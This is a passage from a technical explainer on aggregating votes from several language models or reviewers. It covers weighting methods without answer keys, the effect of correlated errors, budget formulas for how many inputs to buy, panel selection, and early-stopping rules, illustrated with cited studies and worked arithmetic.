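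The strongest coupling on all three tasks was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the poster, couplings within a developer's family consistently exceed those across families, but in its own figures for summaries, the coupling between the two DeepSeek models averaged 0.098, compared with 0.111 for pairs from different families.

### Weights without an answer key

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for learning weights from votes alone. It needs votes from the same sources on many items. It first treats the majority answers as correct and estimates each source's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability of each answer on each item, re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

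The method assumes independent errors, so it can overestimate the accuracy of panel members that make the same errors. Suppose a panel has three copies of a model that is 60% accurate and two independent models that are each 80% accurate. The copies always form the majority, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of the better models at 56%. It therefore keeps following the copies and is right 60% of the time, whereas the correct weights would make the panel 83.2% accurate. Real panels are less extreme, but Kohli found that neither this method nor weights based on accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting.

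Ai and colleagues estimate accuracies from how often pairs of models agree. With two options and independent errors, two models' agreement rate g satisfies

2g₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three models give three such equations, which can be solved for the three accuracies:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)

If model 1 agrees with each of the others on 66% of items and they agree with each other on 58%, the solution gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 without any labeled items. But if models 2 and 3 share many errors and agree on 90% of items, with the true accuracies unchanged, the same equations estimate 0.95 for each of them and 0.68 for model 1. A vote with weights based on those estimates is right 74% of the time, while model 1 alone is right 90% of the time.

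Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy designed the *surprisingly popular* rule (2017) for questions that most people get wrong. Each respondent answers and also predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% say yes and expect 95% to agree, while 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 92%, but only 80% vote for it, so the rule picks "no". The rule fails if there is no informed minority, or if that minority doesn't foresee the majority's mistake.

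Ai and colleagues infer models' predictions of each other's answers from past votes instead of asking for them. Each prediction is the chance that one model gives a certain answer when another gives a particular answer. With two options, the surprisingly popular rule then becomes a vote that weights each model by its average rate of disagreement with the others. This works poorly when models are independent and better than chance, because the accurate ones agree with each other most. Their *inverse surprisingly popular* rule replaces each prediction with the one that would apply if the other model had answered differently, which weights each model by its average rate of agreement. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this risks giving too much weight to models that share errors, because they also agree often.

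They tested these ideas on four models, using UltraFeedback (choosing the better of two AI responses), MMLU (four-option exam questions) and data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that wants to know which women will drop out of its maternal health phone service.

| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
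| Log-odds weights, estimated accuracies | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

Across 16 panels and the three datasets, log-odds weights based on agreement rates beat majority voting in about 98% of cases. Some of the gain probably comes from settling ties, which are common with four voters. On MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, the correct answer can at best tie in a plain vote, which was right 17.2% of the time. The estimated weights raised this to 24.8%.

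### Five rules and no consistent gain

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion. They gave yes/no or true/false questions to five open-weight models from the Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen families, and drew 25 samples per model for each kind of response: a direct answer, an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, and a prediction of how language models would vote. They compared five rules: majority vote, the surprisingly popular rule, taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by stated confidence, and weighting votes by predicted popularity.

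The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set of questions about events after the models' training data ended. The results in the table are averages over the models.

| Rule | HLE (35 questions) | BoolQ (100) | Future events (100) | Com2Sense (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 20% | 72% | 51% | 64% |
| Majority | 19% | 74% | 50% | 46% |
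| Most confident answer | 16% | 72% | 52% | 48% |
| Weighted by confidence | 16% | 74% | 51% | 46% |
| Weighted by predicted popularity | 19% | 72% | 49% | 44% |
| Surprisingly popular | 19% | 74% | 50% | 50% |

Pooling all five models, with 125 votes per question, didn't produce a consistent winner either. The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using those predictions to flag risky questions for a search or a human check, not to choose answers.

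Some of these numbers need careful interpretation because HLE kept questions that leading models had got wrong. On yes/no questions, this selection biases the models' answers towards the wrong side, which may explain why accuracy was far below chance and why reversing the surprisingly popular rule scored 80%.

The large drop on Com2Sense looks like an artefact. For gpt-oss-20b, a single sample was right 62.5% of the time and the majority vote 38.9%. For both figures to be correct, samples must have been right at least 39% of the time, on average, on the questions the majority got wrong. With votes that close, the winning answer would often change from one run to the next, yet raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed it on only 1.5% of Com2Sense questions. A difference in prompting or in counting the answers seems a more likely cause than voting.

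To test whether models agree even when a question has no correct answer, the same study showed them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models gave the same answer more often than their overall preferences for each letter would explain, with correlations of up to 0.35. They may share habits, such as choosing a letter that appears in the string. Models can therefore agree for reasons other than shared knowledge, but the test doesn't measure how much such habits contribute to mistakes on real questions.

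The five rules differ from the methods that produced gains for Ai and Balasubramanian and their colleagues mainly in the information they use to set weights. The rules use only what models report about the current question, whereas the successful methods estimate each model's reliability from its votes on many other items. The successful tests also used models that were mostly right, and had thousands of items on two of the three tasks in each study. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each accuracy is 8 to 10 points, so a gain of one or two points would be hard to detect.

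The baselines also differ. Ai and colleagues measured their gains against a majority vote, and on MMLU their weighted vote was still less accurate than the best model.

With two options, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, whereas in Li and Li's example they scattered. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' view that two-option questions are the most favourable setting for voting is therefore doubtful.

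### What good weights cost

Weights based on too few labelled items can make a vote less accurate than equal weights would. Suppose three independent reviewers all have a true accuracy of 0.7, and a team tests each on 50 labelled patches. Scores of 40, 33 and 32 would not be unusual, since the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. Log-odds weights based on these scores let the first reviewer overrule the other two, so the weighted vote is right 70% of the time, compared with 78.4% for equal weights.

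Covariance weights are even more fragile. If the true correlation in the example with the negative weight is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the weights chosen for 0.8 give the right answer 79.2% of the time, less often than A alone. Kahn warns that estimated weights are sensitive to sources that nearly duplicate one another, and cites the prevailing view that simple averages usually beat more complex models. In his simulations with ten experts, simple averages did as well as the full model once the correlation reached 0.5. The rule that assumed independence got much worse as correlation and the number of experts grew.

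A team can avoid assumptions about dependence by counting, for every possible pattern of votes, how often each answer was correct. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses this method. Three models produce 8 patterns, ten produce 1,024, and thirteen, the most the paper combines, produce 8,192. With 500 labelled items, at least half the patterns for ten models would have no data.

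Simpler learned rules need less labeled data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that two learned rules perform about equally well on 94 items, which suggests that a weighted sum captures most of the available benefit. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares ways to use a small set of labels with a panel of judges. Calibrating the whole panel, so that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, usually worked better than dropping the least accurate judges.

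Unlabelled votes are cheaper, but a method may need many of them. *AGORA* (2026), which learns the reliability of AI judges from their ratings, needed several times fewer items than Dawid and Skene's method to reach the same accuracy. Its advantage over a plain mean was larger when the judges differed more in reliability. Like any method that learns from the judges alone, it inherits any biases they all share.

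### When the correlations are unknown

A team may know how accurate each source is but not how their judgments are correlated, because it has no records of them judging the same items. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) look for the rule with the best guaranteed result whatever the correlations are. With two possible truths and two possible actions, that rule is to use the best source and ignore the rest.

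Their example is a treatment worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to one with flu, where the two diseases are equally common. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Treating every patient with a cough is worth ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20), or 8.5 per patient. Treating every patient who has a cough *or* no fever is worth 8.75 if the symptoms are independent given the disease. But that rule is worth only 7.5 if having a cough and having no fever overlap as much as possible in Covid patients and never occur together in flu patients.

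If three reviewers are each 70% accurate and their errors always occur two to an item, the majority is wrong on 45% of items. A majority vote therefore guarantees only 55% accuracy, while relying on any one of the reviewers guarantees 70%.

This is a very cautious standard. Even a modest set of items that all the sources have judged can rule out the worst correlations, and ignoring the weaker sources is then no longer automatically justified. The advice also changes when there are more than two actions. If doctors can also give a second treatment that helps flu patients and harms Covid patients to the same degree, using either symptom for both decisions guarantees 15, while using cough for the Covid treatment and fever for the flu treatment guarantees 17.

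## Choosing sources and numbers on a fixed budget

Before a team can weight votes, it must decide how many to buy and from whom. The simplest approach is to decide both before any answers arrive. The team can then send all the requests at once, though some of the votes may turn out to be unnecessary.

### How many inputs to buy

Suppose a team averages n numerical estimates, such as several models' scores for how risky a patch is. The estimates are right on average, each has error variance σ², every pair of errors has correlation ρ, and each estimate costs c. Adding the price to the expected squared error gives the total loss:

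L(n) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) + cn

A plain average is the right choice in this case, because equal weights are optimal when forecast errors are all equally correlated, as *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) notes. Another estimate lowers the squared error by about σ²(1 − ρ)/n² and costs c. The loss is smallest where these are equal:

n* = σ√((1 − ρ)/c)

The price per input, c, has to be in the same units as the squared error. A single right-or-wrong vote at p = 0.7 has variance σ² = 0.21. If an input costs 24 cents, setting c = 0.002 means the team values one unit of squared error at $120. With these values, the formula gives 10.2 inputs if errors are independent and 7.9 if ρ is 0.4.

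| Inputs | Total loss, ρ = 0 | Total loss, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.119 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.117 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.130 |

Correlation lowers the best number of inputs only from about 10 to 8, but it raises the total loss from about 0.04 to 0.12. Most of that loss is the shared part, σ²ρ = 0.084, which stays the same however many inputs the team buys. Less correlated sources are therefore worth paying for. Reducing ρ from 0.4 to 0.3 would save about 0.018, which is as much as nine inputs cost.

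The exact number of inputs matters little. At ρ = 0.4, buying five instead of eight raises the loss by only 3%. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026) similarly finds that five to ten forecasters provide most of the benefit of averaging economists' forecasts.

All these figures are for squared error, and the best number of votes for a majority verdict can be very different. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $120 and each vote costs 24 cents. With independent votes at p = 0.7, it pays to buy 23. At ρ = 0.4, under the Beta mixture used earlier for three votes, it pays to buy only five. In that case, going from one vote to three adds 2.2 percentage points of accuracy, and going from three to five adds 0.8. Going from five to seven adds slightly less than the 0.4 points needed to cover the 48 cents for two more votes.

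A team can also spend its budget on better judgments instead of more of them. Arrhenius and Markström compare one juror who spends all the available time on a case with three who each spend a third of it. They assume that errors are independent and that accuracy rises linearly with time from 50%. If the full time brings one juror to 80%, each of the three reaches only 60%, and their majority is right 64.8% of the time. The group can outperform the single juror only if its members learn more than twice as fast, perhaps because they teach each other.

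Diminishing returns on each reviewer's time favour dividing it among several reviewers. If an engineer reaches an accuracy of 0.75 in 15 minutes and 0.8 in 45, the majority vote of three engineers with 15 minutes each will be right 84.4% of the time, provided their errors are independent. At ρ = 0.4, the formula for three correlated votes gives 77.4%, so one engineer with 45 minutes is better. The same choice arises between one long chain of reasoning from a model and three short ones.

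### Repeats or new sources

A second answer from one source often costs less than a first answer from another. Let c₁ be the cost of adding a source, c₂ the cost of each answer from it, and ρ the correlation between two answers from the same source. Assume for now that different sources are independent. If m sources give r answers each, then

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (r − 1)ρ) / (mr)

cost = m(c₁ + rc₂)

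Doubling the number of sources halves the variance and doubles the cost, so the product of the two doesn't depend on m. The best r is the one that makes this product smallest. Apart from the factor σ², the product is

(1 + (r − 1)ρ)(c₁/r + c₂) = c₁(1 − ρ)/r + c₂ρr + c₁ρ + c₂(1 − ρ)

Only the first two terms on the right depend on r. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

r* = √(c₁(1 − ρ) / (c₂ρ))

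At ρ = 0.4, the best number of answers per source is 1.2 if adding a source costs the same as getting an answer, so the team should take about one. If adding a source costs 50 times as much as an answer, the team should take about nine. In the earlier example, a first verdict from Claude Fable 5.2 costs 24 cents and a repeat costs 8, so the cost of adding the model (c₁) is 16 cents and the cost of each answer (c₂) is 8. If other models have similar prices, the best number is 1.7 answers per model. Two answers per model would produce about 7% less variance than one for the same money.

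The rule comes from survey sampling. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, credit it to Kish's 1965 textbook and apply it to a survey of household spending in Laos, where villages correspond to sources and household interviews to answers. Adding a rural village cost about $149, and interviewing a household there cost $24. With ρ at 0.1, it would have been best to interview seven or eight households per village. The survey used 15, so its variance was about 12% higher than that of the best design for the same money.

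Answers from people in one village are usually much less alike than answers from one model. In *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, Aliaga and Ren (2006) found an average ρ of 0.06 across 48 surveys. At that value, a cost ratio of 50 to 1 justifies 28 interviews per village, compared with nine answers per source at ρ = 0.4.

In tests of AI coding, each problem corresponds to a village and each run of the model to an interview. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports measured variances that imply a ρ of about 0.78. At that value, repeats become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem are best if a problem costs 88 times as much as a run. A rough guess at the costs is good enough. If problems cost ten times as much as assumed, using five runs makes the margin of error only 1.3% wider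 than the best number of runs would, and if they cost a tenth as much, 9% wider. However, some repeats are necessary to estimate ρ.

The rule breaks down when the sources share errors, as AI models do. If answers from different sources have correlation ρ′, the variance of the average becomes

σ² × [ρ′ + (ρ − ρ′)/m + (1 − ρ)/(mr)]

The first term stays the same however the team divides its budget. The formula in *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) for testing AI agents that look up information has a similar term, which covers differences between questions.

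The best number of repeats also changes, to

r* = √(c₁(1 − ρ) / (c₂(ρ − ρ′)))

With ρ = 0.4 and ρ′ = 0.3, the best number of answers per source is 2.4 at equal costs, twice as many as before, and 17 at a cost ratio of 50 to 1. The closer ρ′ is to ρ, the less a new source adds beyond what another answer from the same source would. If they are equal, all the answers should come from one source. A team that ignores the correlation between sources will therefore pay for too many of them.

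This formula also minimises squared error. When answers are combined by vote, adding a new model has an advantage that the formula leaves out, because asking the same model again only makes it clearer which answer it gives most often, whether or not that answer is right.

### Choosing the members of a panel

If models make independent errors and all cost the same, a team that can afford k of them should choose the k most accurate. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu prove this in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* by showing that randomly flipping some of a better model's answers can reproduce the behavior of a worse one. Suppose three models err on 10%, 20% and 40% of yes/no items, and the team can afford two. Flipping a random third of the second model's answers raises its error rate to 0.2 × ⅔ + 0.8 × ⅓, or 40%. The altered answers are statistically the same as the third model's,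 so any decision rule that works with the third model can work equally well with the second.

The proof assumes that every model beats chance and is equally likely to err whichever answer is correct, and that the team combines the votes optimally. It guarantees only that the top k models are at least as good as any other choice. In the example, the pair is 90% accurate with either partner, because the best model's vote outweighs either partner's.

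Random flips can't reproduce mistakes that two models share, so the argument fails when errors are correlated. Turkmen and colleagues then measure a model's value by *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A yes/no question with equally likely answers starts with one bit of uncertainty. Let Y be the correct answer, Xⱼ the answer of model j, and Eⱼ a record of whether it is wrong. X_S and E_S are the answers and errors of the models already on the panel S. If errors don't depend on which answer is correct, adding model j gains

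I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S)

The first term measures the new model's accuracy. The second subtracts what the panel's answers already reveal about the new model's answers. The third adds back the dependence between the panel's errors and the new model's, which seems counterintuitive without an example. This table shows the gain, in bits, from adding a second model when both have an accuracy of 0.8.

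| Errors of the two models | Accuracy | Redundancy | Error dependence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same item | 0.278 | −0.029 | +0.073 | 0.322 |
| Independent | 0.278 | −0.096 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Correlated, ρ = 0.5 | 0.278 | −0.366 | +0.153 | 0.065 |
| Identical | 0.278 | −1 | +0.722 | 0 |

An exact copy adds nothing, but the first two terms alone would give it a value of −0.722 bits. The third term corrects this. The term is also positive when the models never fail together, because a mistake by one then guarantees that the other is right. Turkmen and colleagues describe correlated errors as sometimes beneficial. In this example, only negative correlation is beneficial, since the gain falls steadily as ρ rises.

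Comparing every possible panel takes too long when there are many candidates, so they build one greedily:

1. Collect every candidate's answers to a set of labelled items.
2. Choose the model whose answers carry the most information about the correct ones.
3. Calculate how much each remaining model would add to those already chosen.
4. Add the model with the largest gain, and repeat step 3 until the panel has k members.

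Greedily choosing five models out of 12 takes 50 such calculations, compared with 792 to check every possible panel. The greedy method may not find the best panel, because two models that are valuable together may each look unhelpful alone.

The researchers tested the method on medical exam questions from MedMCQA, general exam questions from MMLU and film reviews from IMDB. They turned each exam question into two statements, one true and one false, and asked 12 or 13 models to judge them. They used 80% of the statements to choose the panel and to learn which answer was more often correct for each pattern of votes. They measured errors on the rest. The table shows error rates averaged over 30 evaluations.

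| Models | MedMCQA, most accurate | MedMCQA, greedy | MMLU, most accurate | MMLU, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 16.4% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 16.3% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| 6 | 17.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| 8 | 17.2% | 17.0% | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| 12 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 16.4% | 16.4% |

On MedMCQA, the four most accurate models all came from OpenAI, and their latent correlations with each other were about 0.7 to 0.8. In a typical run, the greedy method selected the two most accurate models and then added models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, whose latent correlations with other families were about 0.4 to 0.5.

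The gains of 0.7 to 0.8 points at five or six models are about as large as the standard deviation between evaluations. Both methods were tested on the same evaluations, so the difference between them may vary less. On MMLU, a plain majority vote of the six most accurate models had an error rate of 14.5%, so combining votes more simply removes about half of the greedy method's advantage there. On IMDB, where the latent correlation averaged 0.90, the differences were no larger than the noise.

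Such a panel may not be worth its price. On MedMCQA, the best five-model panel prevented 0.8 more errors per hundred items than the best single model. If each call cost 24 cents, the four extra calls would be worth it only if a mistake cost more than about $120. Using all 12 models was worse than using one. Counting vote patterns becomes unreliable with so many models, but even with log-odds weights the error rate was 18.2%.

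Choosing sources only for how much they differ also works badly. Without its third term, the method soon picked two of the least accurate models on MedMCQA, and a majority vote of its five-model panel was wrong 22.0% of the time. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) also finds that selecting for accuracy and selecting for diversity each fail, in different ways, in systems where one model summarises the answers of others. Its method does better by adding whichever model most improves the summariser's final answers. Similarly, the replacements that helped Li and colleagues' panels worked by removing strong models that repeated one another's mistakes.

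### Small groups and large groups

The right balance between accuracy and low correlation depends on group size. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) analyses this by sorting forecasters into types. Forecasters of the same type are equally accurate, and their errors covary more with each other than with the errors of other types. For AI models, a type could be a model family.

Suppose a team averages forecasts from types A and B. An A forecast has an error variance of 1 and a B forecast has one of 2, so A is more accurate. But two A forecasts have a covariance of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for two B forecasts and 0.1 for one of each. These are the best mixes:

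| Size of group | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 101 | 30 | 71 |

In a small group, each member's own error makes up much of the average, so accuracy matters most. As the group grows, individual errors cancel and the shared errors remain. If a is the share of A forecasts, the variance of a very large group's average approaches

0.6a² + 0.3(1 − a)² + 0.2a(1 − a)

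The individual variances of 1 and 2 no longer appear. The best share of A is 2/7, or 29%, even though A is the more accurate type. In general, the most accurate type should make up most of a small group, and the type with the least internal covariance should make up most of a large one.

Accuracy can still matter. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* also allows for biased forecasters, whose forecasts err in the same direction on average. It finds that diversity and accuracy trade off linearly in large groups.

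### The labels needed to choose a panel

Choosing a panel requires labelled items, and choosing among more candidate panels requires more of them. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use one part of the labels to rank the judges, a second to fit the rule that combines their votes, and a third to pick the best of the resulting panels. If the third part is small, a mediocre panel can win by luck. The possible error from this grows roughly with √(ln C / v), where C is the number of candidate panels and v is the number of labels used to compare them.

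Zhu and colleagues used seven judges to compare simple combining rules with a full table of vote patterns, across four datasets and five label budgets. The simple rules had a lower squared error in 16 of the 20 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of those. The table did better on artificial data in which the correct answer depended on a particular combination of six judges' votes, but only once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. Its error then fell from 0.224 to 0.061.

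A team can save model calls by testing candidates mainly on items that the current panel fails, since only those items show whether a candidate succeeds where the panel doesn't. *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses this approach to build a panel in which at least one member is right. With comparable numbers of calls, it matched or beat methods that didn't adapt to the panel's failures. According to the paper, such a panel can still mislead its user if the other members give plausible wrong answers.

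### A different panel for each item

A fixed panel costs as much for an easy item as for a hard one. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Cost-Aware LLM-Based Online Dataset Annotation*, propose CaMVo, an algorithm that chooses a subset of models for each item before getting any of their answers to it. CaMVo needs no labelled items.

CaMVo first converts the item's text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. It uses the embedding and its records of earlier items to predict how likely each model is to match the panel's verdict. It lowers the prediction if it has processed few similar items, then adjusts it using the model's overall record. Next, it calculates how reliable each subset's weighted vote would be if the models were independent. It queries the cheapest subset whose reliability exceeds a chosen threshold, or every model if no subset does. Finally, it treats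 the winning answer as correct and updates its records.

Elumar and colleagues tried it with seven models on each of two datasets. Costs are in dollars per million input tokens, added up over the models used.

| Method | MMLU accuracy | MMLU cost | IMDB accuracy | IMDB cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 88.18% | $9.14 | 95.62% | $6.29 |
| CaMVo | 88.27% | $5.66 | 95.45% | $2.83 |
| o3-mini alone | 85.92% | $1.10 | 95.40% | $1.10 |
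| GPT-4o alone | 83.58% | $2.50 | 95.68% | $2.50 |

Compared with asking every model, CaMVo cost 38% less on MMLU at about the same accuracy, and 55% less on IMDB with a loss of 0.17 points of accuracy. But GPT-4o alone was both cheaper and more accurate than CaMVo on IMDB. On MMLU, CaMVo with a lower threshold cost $1.19 and reached 84.88% accuracy, while o3-mini alone was more accurate and cost $1.10. A team without labels, though, wouldn't know which single model to choose. The costs leave out output tokens, so they understate the price of reasoning models such as o3-mini.

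The threshold doesn't guarantee accuracy. The MMLU result in the table used a threshold of 96.5%, but 88.27% of the labels were correct. CaMVo learns from the panel's verdicts, so it can't detect mistakes that most of the panel shares. It also assumes independence and therefore overestimates the value of additional votes, which Elumar and colleagues give as a reason for its weaker results on IMDB.

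Another problem with very low thresholds is that CaMVo may query only one model for an item. That model's answer then always matches the verdict, so the algorithm learns nothing from the item. With a threshold of 75%, accuracy on MMLU fell to 68.8%. Requiring at least three models per item kept accuracy at 81.2% but raised the cost from $0.16 to $1.50.

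## Asking one at a time and stopping early

A team can request inputs one at a time instead of choosing them all in advance, so that it can stop early on easy items and save its money for doubtful ones. To do this, it needs a *stopping rule* for deciding after each input whether to buy another.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic stopping rule, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. Suppose that good and bad patches are equally common and that reviewers err independently. A vote to reject adds the reviewer's log-odds weight, ln(p / (1 − p)), to a running total, and a vote to accept subtracts it. The team rejects the patch when the total reaches an upper boundary, accepts it when the total reaches a lower one, and otherwise buys another vote. If the team will tolerate a chance α of rejecting a good patch and a chance β of accepting a bad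 one, the boundaries are

upper = ln((1 − β) / α) and lower = ln(β / (1 − α))

With α and β both at 5%, these are 2.94 and −2.94. At p = 0.7 each vote is worth 0.85, so a test might run like this:

| Vote | Verdict | Running total | Chance that the patch is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | 0.85 | 70.0% |
| 2 | accept | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 | reject | 0.85 | 70.0% |
| 4 | reject | 1.69 | 84.5% |
| 5 | reject | 2.54 | 92.7% |
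| 6 | reject | 3.39 | 96.7% |

The sixth vote crosses the boundary, and the team rejects the patch. Opposite votes cancel, so only the lead matters. Tallies of 4–0, 5–1 and 24–20 all give 96.7%. If accepting a bad patch is the worse mistake, the team can lower β to 1%. It then needs a lead of six to accept a patch but still only four to reject one.

When the test stops once either side leads by four votes, it is right 96.7% of the time and uses 9.3 votes on average. A fixed-size majority vote needs 19 votes to be as accurate. Voting ends after four votes for about a quarter of patches, but a few need more than twenty.

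*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the same rule for each small step of a very long task, under the name "first-to-ahead-by-k". If samples are independent and every wrong one gives the same answer, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three gives a 36% chance of finishing a million steps without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%.

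### When the remaining votes can't change the winner

Wald's boundaries set how much evidence is needed about whether a verdict is true before stopping. Many recent methods for language models use other stopping rules. The simplest, which statisticians call curtailment, is to stop once the remaining votes can't change which answer wins.

Suppose a team plans B votes, and the leading answer's margin over its nearest rival grows by m votes per call on average. After N calls, the lead is about mN and B − N calls remain. The rule stops when these are equal, at N = B / (1 + m), which saves a share m / (1 + m) of the calls. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, m is 0.4 and the saving is 29%. The maximum saving is half the calls, when the votes are unanimous and m is 1.

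Li and Li replayed stored samples with a budget of 16 and saved 28% of calls on MMLU-Pro and 30% on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems. Savings were smaller where the leading answers were closer. On the MATH problems that Brown and colleagues sampled, savings levelled off at 16% for Llama-3-8B and 26% for Llama-3-70B. The rule doesn't require independent errors, because it allows for every possible sequence of remaining votes, but it also keeps any wrong verdict that the full vote would have reached.

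*EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies curtailment to nine models from seven developers. EMS ranks the models by how often each agreed with the panel on similar earlier questions. It calls the first five together, since fewer can't settle a vote among nine, and then adds one at a time. Over five tests, it averaged 5.84 calls per question and used 44% fewer tokens than the full panel, with the same average accuracy of 87.0%. A fixed top five scored 86.4%, and the best single model scored 84.8% with about a ninth of EMS's tokens.

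Most of the reduction in calls came from stopping early, since calling the models in random order still needed only 6.32 calls. EMS was also faster than the full panel, which has to wait for its slowest model. On a set of algebra problems, EMS averaged 14 seconds per response, compared with 26 for the full panel.

On seven of the paper's 198 GPQA questions, early stopping reportedly gave a wrong answer that the full panel would have corrected. The stopping rule should make this impossible, but the full vote may have come from a separate run in which some models answered differently.

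### When the most frequent answer is clear

A team can save more if it accepts a small risk of changing the outcome. In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced adaptive self-consistency, which samples one model until its most frequent answer is clear. The method compares the two leading answers, which have v₁ and v₂ votes. If every split between them was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the model gives the first answer more often in the long run equals the probability that a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) variable exceeds one half. This is 96.9% for a 4–0 lead and 93.8% for a 5–1 lead.

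Wald's test treats those two results as equally strong because it takes p as known. When p is unknown, the dissenting vote is also evidence that the model's answers are more evenly divided. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) uses prior information about how a model's answers divide. If the two leading answers have known probabilities p₁ and p₂, each vote of lead adds ln(p₁ / p₂) to the evidence for the answer that is ahead, as in Wald's test.

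The 96.9% for four matching answers is the chance of having found the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong. Wald's 96.7% is a similar number but has a different meaning.

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) extends the method to questions whose possible answers aren't known in advance. It reserves some probability for answers that haven't appeared yet. After each sample, it computes a Bayes factor, which compares how well the votes fit the hypothesis that the current leader is the model's most frequent answer with how well they fit the hypothesis that it isn't. Sampling stops when the factor passes a chosen threshold or the budget runs out. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten matched a fixed hundred. The saving in tokens was smaller than the saving in samples, because questions where sampling stops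 early tend to have short solutions.

*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of refusing to answer. After each sample, it estimates the gap between the shares of the two leading answers. If the gap clearly exceeds a threshold, BARS keeps sampling until enough consecutive answers match, then returns the most common answer overall. If the gap stays unclear, it refuses unless the remaining budget looks large enough to settle the question. The table compares these methods with votes of fixed size. Each BARS test used Qwen2.5-7B on 80 questions.

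| Method and test | Fixed calls | Average calls | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS, five tests | 9 | 5.8 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Best-of-∞, MATH-500 | 10 | 3 | same | same |
| Best-of-∞, MATH-500 | 100 | about 10 | same | same |
| BARS, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | 88.8% | 93.8% of the 65 it answered |
| BARS, MATH | 16 | 7.8 | 73.8% | 82.5% of the 40 it answered |

BARS's higher accuracy comes entirely from refusing to answer some questions. The 16-sample vote would have been right on 10 of the 15 GSM8K questions that BARS refused and on 26 of the 40 from MATH. Adding these to BARS's correct answers gives 71 and 59 out of 80, the same scores as the fixed vote. The vote was less reliable on the refused questions, though with so few questions the difference could be due to chance. A simpler rule, which stops when a window of three samples agrees, matched the fixed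 vote on both tests with an average of 4.3 and 6.0 samples and refused nothing.

BARS also has a mode with proven error limits, but it needs too many samples for this use. If the true gap is 0.4, it needs roughly 1,600 to 2,000 samples before it can conclude that the gap is large enough. Liu, Li and colleagues stress that even this guarantee applies to the majority answer, which may not be correct.

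### When the answer is probably true

A team that wants to stop asking once an answer is probably true needs to know how the evidence differs between right and wrong answers. For a single independent vote, the source's accuracy is enough. For anything more complicated, the team has to estimate the difference from labelled items.

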